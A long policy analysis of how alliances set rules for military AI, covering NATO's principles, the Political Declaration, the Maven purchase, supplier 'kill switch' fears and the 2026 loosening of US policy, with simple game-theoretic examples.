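Lawful conduct is what the theory calls a joint product, since it benefits the alliance and also protects the country that practises it. Suppose the ally at 8 gets a further benefit of 5/q from its own level of restraint, q, because restraint helps it avoid prosecutions and protects its government's reputation. It would then settle at 5 rather than drop to 2, even though restraint across the network stayed at 2. Its own weapons would follow stricter rules, but the information it shared could still lead to strikes that those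 rules forbid.

This is a strong objection to any prediction that cautious allies will simply copy the leader. But it applies less to limits that go further than the law requires, as many limits on military AI do. For example, a government might reasonably conclude that existing law allows the autonomous tank hunt that a strict reading of "meaningful human control" rules out. Limits that rest only on policy are easier to give up when a partner's looser rules make them ineffective.

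### Adversaries

The value of restraint among allies also depends on what their enemies do. At the summit in Spain, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do, according to Dawn.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by dropping its limits whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept them. Suppose an alliance and its rival each get 3 if both keep their limits and 2 if both drop them. If only one keeps its limits, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each side gains 1 by dropping its limits in either case, so both drop them and get 2 instead of 3.

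Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. If governments believe that AI could be decisive in this way, a loose rule in Washington may result more from fear of China than from any calculation about allies. An alliance could therefore show little restraint even if its members shared every burden fairly. Observers would find it hard to tell whether fear of a rival or calculation about allies had caused a loose rule, as they do with defence spending.

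The dilemma applies only to restraint that gives up a military advantage. Reliable software and a working off switch also help an army fight, since commanders are reluctant to use weapons that might hit their own troops. Brekelmans argued that rapid Russian and Chinese progress makes it urgent to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and said the two "go hand-in-hand". This argument is most convincing for testing and least convincing for bans.

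Adversaries can also exploit differences between allies' rules. Global Security Review expects them to provoke allied forces just enough to learn which countries' machines will fire. The most cautious ally is the weak point for such an enemy, although a government worried about unlawful strikes would see the ally with the loosest rules that way. A common rule would remove the difference, but it could loosen the strict ally's rule as easily as tighten the leader's. An ally that keeps stricter rules may therefore have to defend them to partners who consider them a military weakness.

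## How does a lead in AI become power over the rules?

An ally with stricter rules than its partners can refuse to sign a looser text, but it cannot veto what the leading ally builds, sells or withholds. Theories of unequal alliances differ on how the stronger side turns such advantages into influence. On one view, the weaker state gives up some independence in exchange for protection. On another, there is no such exchange, and the weaker state accepts the rule the stronger one prefers because having no common rule would be worse.

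### Paying with autonomy

In 1991, the political scientist James Morrow described how allies of unequal strength trade security for autonomy. The weaker state gains security, which Morrow defined as the ability to preserve the arrangements it already values. The stronger state gains autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes it wants, for example through bases on its ally's land or influence over its ally's policies. Allies of equal strength instead combine their armies. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. According to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow expected unequal alliances to last longer because a small state's bases are useful to its protector whatever the size of the small state's army.

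For military AI, the model implies that a smaller ally will accept the leader's rules, or at least tolerate weapons that it would not field itself, as part of what it gives in return for protection. The model does not predict what happens when the smaller ally becomes stronger. Some scholars of South Korea have argued that a growing state will reclaim the autonomy it gave up, but Miyaoka found that Japan did not. Japan's military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and it has taken on wider duties alongside American forces. Yet the area of American bases in Japan barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments towards them mostly grew.

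One of Miyaoka's explanations is that the bases also protect Japan, since an attack would probably draw in the American troops stationed there. A shared targeting system could work the same way. An ally that connects its radars to American software gains protection but loses some control over how others use its data, and it cannot regain that control without losing the protection.

In a footnote to their 1966 paper, 25 years before Morrow, Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a similar exchange was possible. Some members might supply extra forces to gain influence over alliance policy, while others might give way on policy so that someone else pays more of the cost. They expected this effect to reinforce itself, because allies that get the policy they want value the alliance more and spend more on it, while allies that gave way spend less.

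In the earlier worked example, the large ally valued another unit of common defence at 8/Q and bought 6.67 units. The small ally valued it at 2/Q, also had its own border to guard, and bought 1.33. Suppose the small ally now accepts the large ally's rules for autonomous weapons, and the two values become 9/Q and 1/Q. The total rises from 8 to 9. The large ally buys about 7.9 units and the small ally about 1.1, so the small ally's share of the cost falls from 17% to 12.5%. Anyone who looked only at budgets would conclude that the small ally was free-riding more, because budgets don't show that it gave up a rule in exchange.

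This fits poorly with the same paper's argument that smaller allies usually bargain better than large ones. A small ally that can hold out and receive 8 units of defence for nothing has no reason to concede a rule as well. The two arguments are compatible only if the large ally can credibly withhold something. It can withhold software, test results and satellite images, but it cannot easily withhold deterrence, because an attack on the small ally would harm it too. Smaller allies will therefore probably keep their bargaining advantage over nuclear protection, but lose some of it as their defence comes to depend on AI that a supplier can withhold.

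### Power without a trade

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of how states govern radio, telephones and satellites, the political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that governments mostly knew a common arrangement would help them all but disagreed over which one to choose. He described them as disputing points on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no side can do better unless another does worse. Many theorists instead explained international agreements as solutions to situations like the prisoner's dilemma.

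In the earlier example of two labelling formats, the leader gets 6 and the smaller ally gets 5 if both use the leader's format. If both use the smaller ally's format, these numbers are reversed. Both outcomes add up to 11, so neither is more efficient. Krasner argued that power decides the outcome by determining who takes part, who moves first or what each side gets if the talks fail.

A leader that moves first has put its format into thousands of systems before the talks begin. The smaller ally can then only adopt that format, for a payoff of 5, or stay apart, for a payoff of 1. The leader may also lose less if the talks fail. Suppose its own forces are so large that it would get 4 without a common format. It would then gain only 1 by adopting the smaller ally's format, while the smaller ally would gain 4 by adopting the leader's. The leader can therefore wait, without needing to threaten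 anyone or offer anything in return.

If an ally has traded away a rule, as in Morrow's account, it should be able to point to something it received and could ask for more next time, whereas an ally that only chose the best option left to it, as in Krasner's, would have nothing to point to. An observer may not be able to tell these cases apart from the ally's signature, or know whether the ally signed because it agreed with the text.

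Krasner's cases also suggest when weaker states have influence. Governments formed no regime for satellite photography or for radio broadcasts across borders, where capability was very uneven and they disagreed on basic principles. They did form regimes for radio frequencies and telecommunications, which no state could settle alone. If military AI follows this pattern, allies will struggle to agree on limits to the leader's weapons when it fights alone, but they will have more influence where it needs their data, territory or signatures.

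### Who writes the first draft

NATO's AI principles are the clearest case of allies adopting one member's wording. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, after a 15-month process in which an advisory board of outside experts also consulted officials from close partner countries. Stanley-Lockman found that in August 2021 the United States was still the only country to have formally adopted ethical principles for defence AI. NATO agreed its six principles two months later. The US-led declaration followed in 2023.

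The table compares three texts: the Pentagon's principles as listed in *A Closer Look*, from its former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC); NATO's 2021 strategy; and the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023.

| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Political Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | National and international law, including human rights law "as applicable" | International law, especially the law of war, with legal reviews as one possible step; human rights law does not appear |
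| Responsibility | Staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | The same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" | "Appropriate care"; senior officials oversee high-consequence uses |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Transparency | Relevant staff understand the system and can audit its data and design | "Appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO or members | A state's own defence staff can audit the system; training guards against trusting the machine too much |
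| Reliability | Defined uses; tests of safety, security and effectiveness | Defined uses; tests of safety, security and robustness, including NATO or national certification | Defined uses; "rigorous" tests of safety, security and effectiveness; monitoring of systems that keep learning |
| Control | Staff can switch off a system that misbehaves | The same, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Switching off is an example of an appropriate safeguard |

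Each of the Pentagon's five principles has a counterpart in NATO's list, often in nearly the same words. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), calls the two sets "substantially similar". The allies' most important addition was a principle of lawfulness that refers to human rights law. They also put explainability in a principle's title, mentioned human-machine interaction and allowed for certification by NATO. None of these additions forbids anything the American text permits, although certification could have practical effects if allies used it.

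Similar wording shows who wrote first, but it does not prove that the allies gave way. The Pentagon's principles are general enough that most democratic governments could have written them, and an ally might copy good wording to save time, which would take nothing from the leader. The first draft matters more for what it leaves out. Discussions that begin with a list of principles for careful development tend to end with a longer list of the same kind, and a government that wanted to limit particular weapons would have had to raise the subject itself.

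The declaration shows that being first is not always enough to set the rules. When Washington published its original version in February 2023, no other state publicly endorsed it. A norm with one supporter is of little use, so the United States had to negotiate. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, compared the two versions and found mostly small wording changes. "Deliberate" steps against bias became "proactive" ones, NATO's word. The new text required systems to be transparent as well as auditable, and it warned against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestions without thinking.

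A much larger change concerned nuclear weapons. The February text called on states to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using them. Many of the governments that Washington wanted as signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would make the weapons look legitimate, so Washington dropped the clause. The country with the greatest military AI capability gave up a provision that matched its own policy because it needed other countries' signatures more than they needed its declaration.

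The change did not make the declaration more demanding for the United States. The final text in November also loosened the opening of the February version (U.S. Department of State, 2023) somewhat. States were now to apply the measures at "relevant stages" of a system's life cycle instead of "across the life cycle."

American practice also shaped how the endorsing states would interpret the declaration. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on it, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks published a commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's principle and give the reviews in Directive 3000.09 as examples of senior oversight. They also explain that the transparency measure gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to audit its systems, so a Danish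 officer could not rely on the declaration to find out how an American targeting program reached its conclusions.

### What comes with a purchased system

NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, without competitive bidding. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told Janes, a defence publisher, that Maven was already in use in nine NATO countries. NATO bought it partly because planners had long had to consult several incompatible systems to look up a unit's supplies or a possible target. Maven merges separate databases into one that staff can search. American commands already relied on it heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

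Developers make some safety decisions before such a product arrives. A think-tank essay from CEPA lists three: which data to use, how to label them and what counts as an acceptable outcome. Suppose a program searches images of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are tanks, and gives each vehicle a score. With a strict threshold, it flags 40 of the tanks and 10 other vehicles. With a looser one, it flags 48 tanks and 95 other vehicles. The looser setting misses fewer tanks, but about two-thirds of its suggestions are wrong, and a tired analyst may approve some of them. Neither setting breaks NATO's principles, but the choice between them affects civilians more than most sentences in the strategy do.

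The buyer can change a setting like this if the supplier exposes it and the buyer's staff understand it. NATO cannot as easily change the data that taught the program what a tank looks like. The buyer's control depends on the contract and on its own expertise, so an ally with fewer engineers has less control. The CEPA essay warned more generally that the companies building military AI were deciding ethics policies for themselves.

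NATO kept other decisions. Maven does not determine when a commander opens fire, and rules of engagement and national caveats still apply. It is also designed to let users add tools from other companies. Janes quoted a senior NATO officer, Vice Admiral Morley, who wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints and said the alliance was "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do. That remark suggests NATO installed the system first and expected to work out some of the constraints through use.

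NCIA, the agency that bought the software, described it as helping commanders use AI "safely and securely", but its announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), does not mention the six principles. A press release is weak evidence about a contract, and the agency may well have checked the software against the principles. But speed was a selling point, and the six-month purchase left allies little time to negotiate over design.

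Members could also stay out. France and Germany opted out of the €480 million deal, and France built its own system, Arcadia, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a digest of a Euronews report. Both countries are large enough to consider an alternative, but it is doubtful that Estonia had a similar choice.

A capability gap gives a supplier leverage. Suppose Maven is worth 10 to an ally and the best alternative is worth 6. The ally will tolerate conditions that reduce Maven's value to it by up to 4 before it changes supplier. After several years, its staff have trained on Maven and its data are in Maven's formats, so changing would lose it a further 3, and it will tolerate a reduction of up to 7. If a European company raised the value of the alternative to 9, that figure would fall to 4. The supplier's leverage therefore depends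 more on the gap between its product and the next best one than on the total gap in chips or models.

European governments appear to understand this. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues reported in November 2026 that European defence ministries were looking for ways to rely less on American technology (*Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*). Some officials, including Admiral Vandier, doubt that Europe has an equivalent yet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

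### Access and the "kill switch"

A supplier can also influence its customers after the sale, by cutting them off or by attaching conditions. In early 2025, fear spread in Europe that the American F-35 fighter, which Britain and several other allies fly, had a "kill switch", a hidden means of disabling it from abroad. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied this. In March 2025, Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and resumed after Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but the pause showed how quickly a government can withdraw help that an army uses every day.

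In October 2026, Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, a military satellite service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink network. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the use of interceptor drones. The service continued for slower uses. The restrictions amounted to an operational limit on a class of weapons, and Ukraine's commanders had not set that limit.

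It was also unclear who had imposed the limits. Kyiv blamed Washington. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the US military decides such limits, and President Trump said that he had not imposed them, as Fox and Lion summarised the exchange. If nobody admits to setting a rule, the army bound by it has nobody to ask for an exception. NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability does not help here, because it concerns the people who use AI rather than those who control its connections.

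Palantir executive Louis Mosley tried to reassure European customers by saying that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. That may be true if the software runs on NATO's own servers, though Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. But a supplier could still have influence by withholding updates, because military software becomes less useful over time without them. Mosley's statement doesn't address this slow decline, which would be easier to use in a negotiation than the sudden failure that worries generals most.

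Conditions on access can also work before delivery. Washington decides which NATO allies may use the most advanced American models, and therefore which of them can use those models to search their own software for flaws. In principle, it could ask for matching rules on security or use in return for access. In Morrow's terms that would be a trade, because the ally would know what it was getting and what it was giving up.

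Cutting off an ally also harms the leading country. Every demonstration that American technology can stop working strengthens the case for a European rival and reduces American income and influence from sales. Palantir had to defend itself within days of the events in Ukraine, though it had nothing to do with them. Washington therefore has good reason to use this power rarely, but smaller allies that cannot predict when it will do so may adjust their behaviour anyway.

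### Technical standards

NATO members are formally equal when they write the alliance's standards, but some have more influence than others. A custodian, normally from one member country, keeps the draft of a standard and incorporates the other members' comments. That job suits a ministry that can spare an expert for several years and has systems on which to test the proposal.

The leading ally can also create its own forum. The Pentagon's JAIC set up the AI Partnership for Defense, where the Pentagon and its partners discuss responsible military AI. Stanley-Lockman treated it and NATO as the two established venues for this work. Allies that join can comment on the agenda, but the Pentagon organises the meetings. Stanley-Lockman argued that learning should go both ways, because several allies had developed procedures the Pentagon could learn from.

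Many standards are set without a committee. Link 16, the radio network on which allied aircraft and ships exchange target tracks, began as an American system, and NATO's standard for its messages parallels the US military's own. Maven could become a standard in a similar way, but faster. In August 2025, NATO's training centre in Norway began preparing to use Maven in the exercises it directs, and credited Palantir with developing, delivering and implementing it, according to Joint Warfare Centre (2025). Officers from many countries will learn to plan with Maven's categories and screens. Companies that want to sell NATO new tools will have to make them work with Maven's data, whatever a committee later recommends.

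This is Krasner's first-mover advantage, and smaller allies gain from it too. Common software may end years of trouble with incompatible databases, and an ally can accept American data standards while keeping its own rules on the use of force. But this becomes difficult when a data format cannot record those rules. If a shared target record has no field for "human approval required", for instance, a cautious ally cannot attach that condition to the data it sends.

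### When the company sets the limits

AI companies also make some of these rules. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic went to court, and its rival OpenAI soon reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

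In the dispute, Anthropic could keep its models out of uses it opposed, but it could not set a rule for the American armed forces, which had other suppliers. The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted by asking, though it could punish the company and replace its product. A supplier's restraint is a weak safeguard when several companies sell similar models and one will accept the customer's conditions. Restraint would be a stronger safeguard if one company had a long lead, or if the leading companies adopted the same limits.

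Allied governments had no part in the argument, but its result could affect them. The president's order applied to American agencies, so it did not directly cover a European ministry with its own contract. Whether it could affect allies through other suppliers is less clear. NATO's version of Maven includes large language models, and NCIA did not say whose. If Palantir changes the models in its product to satisfy the Pentagon, its largest military customer, NATO might receive the same change. Allies could then lose Anthropic's limits without having asked to, whether they agreed with those limits or found them inconvenient.

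Small countries already rely on commercial terms for many things, but the consequences are more serious in military use. A parliament can pass a law forbidding fully autonomous weapons, but it cannot make an American company keep a matching clause in its contract with Washington, and it may not learn that the clause has changed.

### Where capability did not bring control

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, though neither was an obvious candidate to do so. Stanley-Lockman's 2021 survey placed the Netherlands and Germany among the allies with the least developed views on responsible military AI, and left out South Korea because it had published no views on the subject. Less than two years later, the two governments brought military powers and smaller states together in The Hague, where representatives of 57 governments agreed on a call to action. Those governments included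 every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

As hosts of the summit, the Netherlands and South Korea chose the participants and set the agenda, widening it from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Krasner counted choosing participants among the ways states exercise power, and here two middle-sized allies did so. Hosting gave them much less control over states' weapons. Their call to action invited states to develop national principles without specifying the content, and Washington used the same summit to present its own declaration.

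The nuclear clause that signatories had kept out of the American declaration returned at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. About 60 of the 100 countries present promised to keep human control over nuclear weapons decisions, and China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. This was already American policy, so smaller allies were not imposing a rule on their leader. Seoul is better evidence that the leader sometimes needs a forum it does not run, perhaps because states that distrust an American text may accept similar words from another host.

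A country does not need the most computing power to write a careful policy on military AI. France and Australia had the most detailed published views of any ally in Stanley-Lockman's survey, and Britain and Canada were developing theirs. France sorted its systems into risk levels by how critical they were, and Australia published a risk matrix with its method for ethical AI in defence. Some of these policies went into more procedural detail than the Pentagon's five principles. Stanley-Lockman found that many allies were trying either to emulate those principles or to distinguish their own approach from them, and that the differences came mainly from civilian ideas about accountability and trust that allies had brought into defence.

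A national policy controls an ally's own conduct, but applying it requires information. An officer judging a program's risk must know how it was trained and how it fails, and when the software is purchased, the supplier holds most of that knowledge. France has its own policy and its own command system, so it can ask a French ministry and French engineers. An ally that uses an American system may need a contract that gives it the right to ask the same questions, even if its policy is just as careful.

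## What happened to allied commitments when the United States changed course?

NATO took much of the wording of its AI principles from the Pentagon while the Pentagon was adding to its own safety rules. In 2025 and 2026 the United States began to loosen those rules, while its lead in military AI remained very large. This shift is a rough natural test of two ideas. If smaller allies had been free-riding on American rules, they should now write more of their own. If their commitments depended on American leadership, those commitments should weaken too.

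A government repeals a commitment when it withdraws or replaces the text. It neglects one when it leaves the text in place but stops implementing it, and it reaffirms one when it restates or extends the text after circumstances have changed. Neglect is harder to date than repeal, so a list of texts still in force can overstate how many commitments governments are still implementing.

### What Washington changed

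The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that military AI was a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. He ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He also listed testing and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers", and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement Congress has not put into law.

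Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Under earlier contracts, the law, Pentagon policy and the supplier's terms could all limit what a program did. The new clause removes the limits set by the supplier, and the Barrier Removal Board may be able to suspend parts of Pentagon policy. It is unclear whether the board can waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 gives that power to the Deputy Secretary, and only for urgent military need.

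On 5 June President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its associated guidance, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The guidance had prohibited, among other uses, removing people from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. Nine months before the change, a commission of experts advising the REAIM summits had urged governments to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Trump's published text forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex may cover them, and the omission does not show that Washington wants a machine to launch them, but the change repealed a public restraint.

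Most of the memorandum is about how the government should adopt AI, and much of it resembles what the allies agreed in 2021. The table compares NATO's six principles with the two American texts.

| NATO principle | American texts of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Kept. AI must operate in line with law and policy |
| Responsibility and accountability | Partly kept. Commanders answer for free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties |
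| Explainability and traceability | No direct counterpart, though staff must learn what AI can and cannot do |
| Reliability | Kept, with a definition and a duty to test |
| Governability | Kept as "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action |
| Bias mitigation | Replaced by a ban on "ideological bias" |

NATO's principle on bias covers problems such as a program misjudging people of one ethnic group, while Trump and Hegseth were concerned with models that have a political slant. A targeting program could easily satisfy one rule and break the other. The accountability section is also narrower than NATO's. It makes commanders responsible for protecting the constitutional rights and privacy of American citizens, which does little for a Danish citizen whose data passes through an American system or for a family living near a target. The law of war still protects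 those people, and Trump did name precise operations that spare civilians as one purpose of military AI.

The International Centre for Defence and Security concluded in November 2026 that the United States had "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy, and that Europeans had been caught off guard because they had expected American policy, and the weapons they bought from the United States, to stay within the agreed principles. It added that the allies' unity on these questions had always depended on American leadership. The texts support the Centre's first judgment on explainability, bias and the general preference for speed, but less well on lawfulness, reliability and control. One expert told Breaking Defense that, rhetoric aside, the memorandum contained more continuity than change. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,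 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view and dismisses the assurances about civil liberties as "lip service".

US policy became clearer about what "reliable" means. In 2025 the German Marshall Fund pointed out that the US AI Action Plan called for "secure and reliable" systems without defining either word. The 2026 memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition doesn't specify what the government will require, but testers can use it.

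Trump also ordered agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or alter it without the government's knowledge. European buyers want much the same guarantee from their American suppliers. Allies appear only once in the memorandum, where Trump asks the State Department to plan how to work with them against threatening foreign technology.

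### What stayed in force

Directive 3000.09 matters most to allies because it governs the American weapons that may be used alongside theirs. The Department of Defense issued the latest public edition in January 2023. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. Neither of the 2026 texts mentions those principles by name, but Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

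Trump's 90-day deadline for a new edition passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had published nothing by early December. A veteran of earlier Pentagon policy debates told Breaking Defense that the deadline was workable if the changes were modest. The delay may mean that officials want larger changes, disagree about them, or have finished a text but not released it. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried rewrite for American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

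The new edition will not end the uncertainty, because Trump ordered a review every year. The first edition lasted ten years, so an ally that referred to the directive in a contract or joint plan could assume the text would outlast the project. Allies may now have to check it annually.

Congress can slow these changes more than it can prevent them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, report annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence act for 2026 also requires a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI, and requires a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate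 committee had approved further rules by July. The reports the Pentagon must send go to American legislators, so an allied parliament would learn only what Congress or the Pentagon chose to make public.

American diplomacy also changed less than the Pentagon's language did. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the United States still held that people remain responsible for the use of force, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. The talks ended on 6 March 2026, two months after Hegseth's strategy.

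The Pentagon's organisation is changing faster than its directive. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, officials expect the secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has. A review that needs approval from three senior officials suits a few expensive weapons but may come under strain when a command wants many cheap ones at once.

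### The case for moving faster

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new policy as a way to give soldiers the best AI while ensuring its responsible use. Trump argues that slow adoption is dangerous. He accused earlier administrations of burdening the armed forces with bureaucracy while rivals fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. On this view, an army that waits for perfect software may lose soldiers to an enemy that did not wait, or fail to deter a war.

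Fielding a new system quickly can also reduce mistakes. Suppose a targeting program misidentifies 50 objects a month and its replacement would misidentify 20. If the army spends six months testing the replacement, the old program makes 300 errors in the meantime, compared with 120 if the army fields the new one at once. But the new program might have a hidden flaw that causes 400 errors in its first month, after which the army goes back to the old one and ends up with 650 errors over the six months. Fielding it at once still leads to fewer expected errors unless the chance of such a flaw is above about 34%. If nobody notices the flaw for three months, the threshold falls to about 15%.

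The argument for speed is therefore strongest where users find errors quickly. A supply officer soon learns that a program ordered the wrong engine parts, but an analyst may not learn for months what was in a building that a missile destroyed. Explainability helps users catch such errors early, and it is one of the two NATO principles that the American texts largely leave out.

Trump and Hegseth also treat existing law as a sufficient limit. The law of war applies whatever software a soldier uses, and extra restrictions bind only the countries that accept them. The democratic argument for "any lawful use" is that voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service. That argument is strong against suppliers that want to set limits, but weaker against allied governments, which are also accountable to voters and may have good reasons to want more than the law requires.

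The law also gives little guidance on how much testing a program needs or how many errors are too many. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) gives the example of an American strike that hit a school during the war in Iran. AI reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people checking it failed to catch the mistake. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike may have been a war crime. If these reports are right, the law already applied but did not prevent the error, though a court could still hold someone responsible. A test for outdated data might have prevented the error.

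### Which allied commitments changed?

The table gives the last clearly dated text for each allied commitment and what is known about that commitment since Trump returned to office in January 2025.

| Commitment | Last dated text | Since January 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's strategy and principles | Revised July 2024 | Other bodies still cite the principles | In force |
| NATO Review Board's certification standard | Due by the end of 2023 | Unclear whether the board finished it | Possible neglect |
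| Political Declaration | November 2023, with 58 endorsements a year later | Its joint work appears to have stopped | Neglect |
| Britain | Ethical principles in 2022, detailed rules in November 2024 | Rules still in use, investment rising quickly | In force, with safeguards lagging |
| Germany | 2021 coalition agreement | No clear public evidence either way | Unclear |
| France | 2019 ministerial pledge, 2021 ethics opinion | No clear public evidence either way | Unclear |
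| Netherlands | 2022 government position | Defence minister supported limits in February 2026 | Partly reaffirmed |

NATO's principles have survived because the alliance decides by consensus, so the United States cannot repeal them alone. This also means the other allies cannot issue a stronger version if Washington objects. The survival of the 2024 text therefore shows little about how much support it still has, and the lack of a newer one would not show that Europeans had lost interest.

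Evidence from outside NATO's committees is more informative. The German Marshall Fund notes that the EU's white paper on responsible AI in defence refers to NATO's principles. Most EU countries are also NATO members, so this is a modest reaffirmation by allies acting without the United States. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, still treated the American, British and NATO policies on human involvement as in operation among Australia's partners.

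The effect of the US change of course on the Review Board is harder to judge, because the target date for its certification standard passed while Biden was still president. If the standard is unfinished, the policy change did not cause the original delay, though it may have reduced the pressure to finish.

The Political Declaration is the clearest example of neglect. Endorsing states had used it to share experience and build each other's capacity. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written after the February 2026 REAIM summit, Horowitz and Kahn describe this work as "previously done" and suggest that the summits take it over. A declaration that depends on its sponsor to arrange meetings can lapse even if no government withdraws its signature.

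The national policies of Germany, France and the Netherlands go further than NATO's principles because they reject some weapons outright. In 2019 the French defence minister ruled out giving a fully autonomous machine the power to kill, and the ministry's ethics committee took the same position in 2021. The Dutch government said in 2022 that it opposed autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control. Germany's governing parties made a similar promise in their 2021 coalition agreement, but such agreements bind only the parties that sign them, and that coalition collapsed in November 2024. German policy could therefore have changed for domestic reasons, regardless of US policy. In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, defended responsible limits but described them as a prisoner's dilemma.

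### Britain's missing brakes

Britain offers the best evidence of a commitment weakening while its text stays the same. Its Ministry of Defence has ethical principles and a detailed rulebook for dependable AI, JSP 936. Cole and Wilkinson argue that money and partnerships are arriving faster than the means to make AI safe, though they do not argue that the government has abandoned its principles or rulebook. They call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

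The British Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so that British systems can learn from battlefield data. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to make the two countries' forces more interoperable. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers worry about depending more on an ally they no longer trust, and about a possible "kill switch" in American systems.

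Their essay makes a good case that safeguards are falling behind, but it cannot show by how much, because Britain publishes a large figure for autonomous systems and none for testing them. The two agreements may also have opposite effects. Ukrainian data could reduce British reliance on American training data, while the September partnership may increase reliance on American systems and practice.

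The warning has since become more urgent. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The threat of such weapons gives the British government reason to move quickly as well as carefully.

### What the capability gap adds

The change of government in Washington best explains the timing of the American turn. When the Biden administration reissued Directive 3000.09 and launched the Political Declaration in 2023, China was already the main rival of the United States, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the American lead over its allies was large. None of these causes can therefore explain the later change in policy alone.

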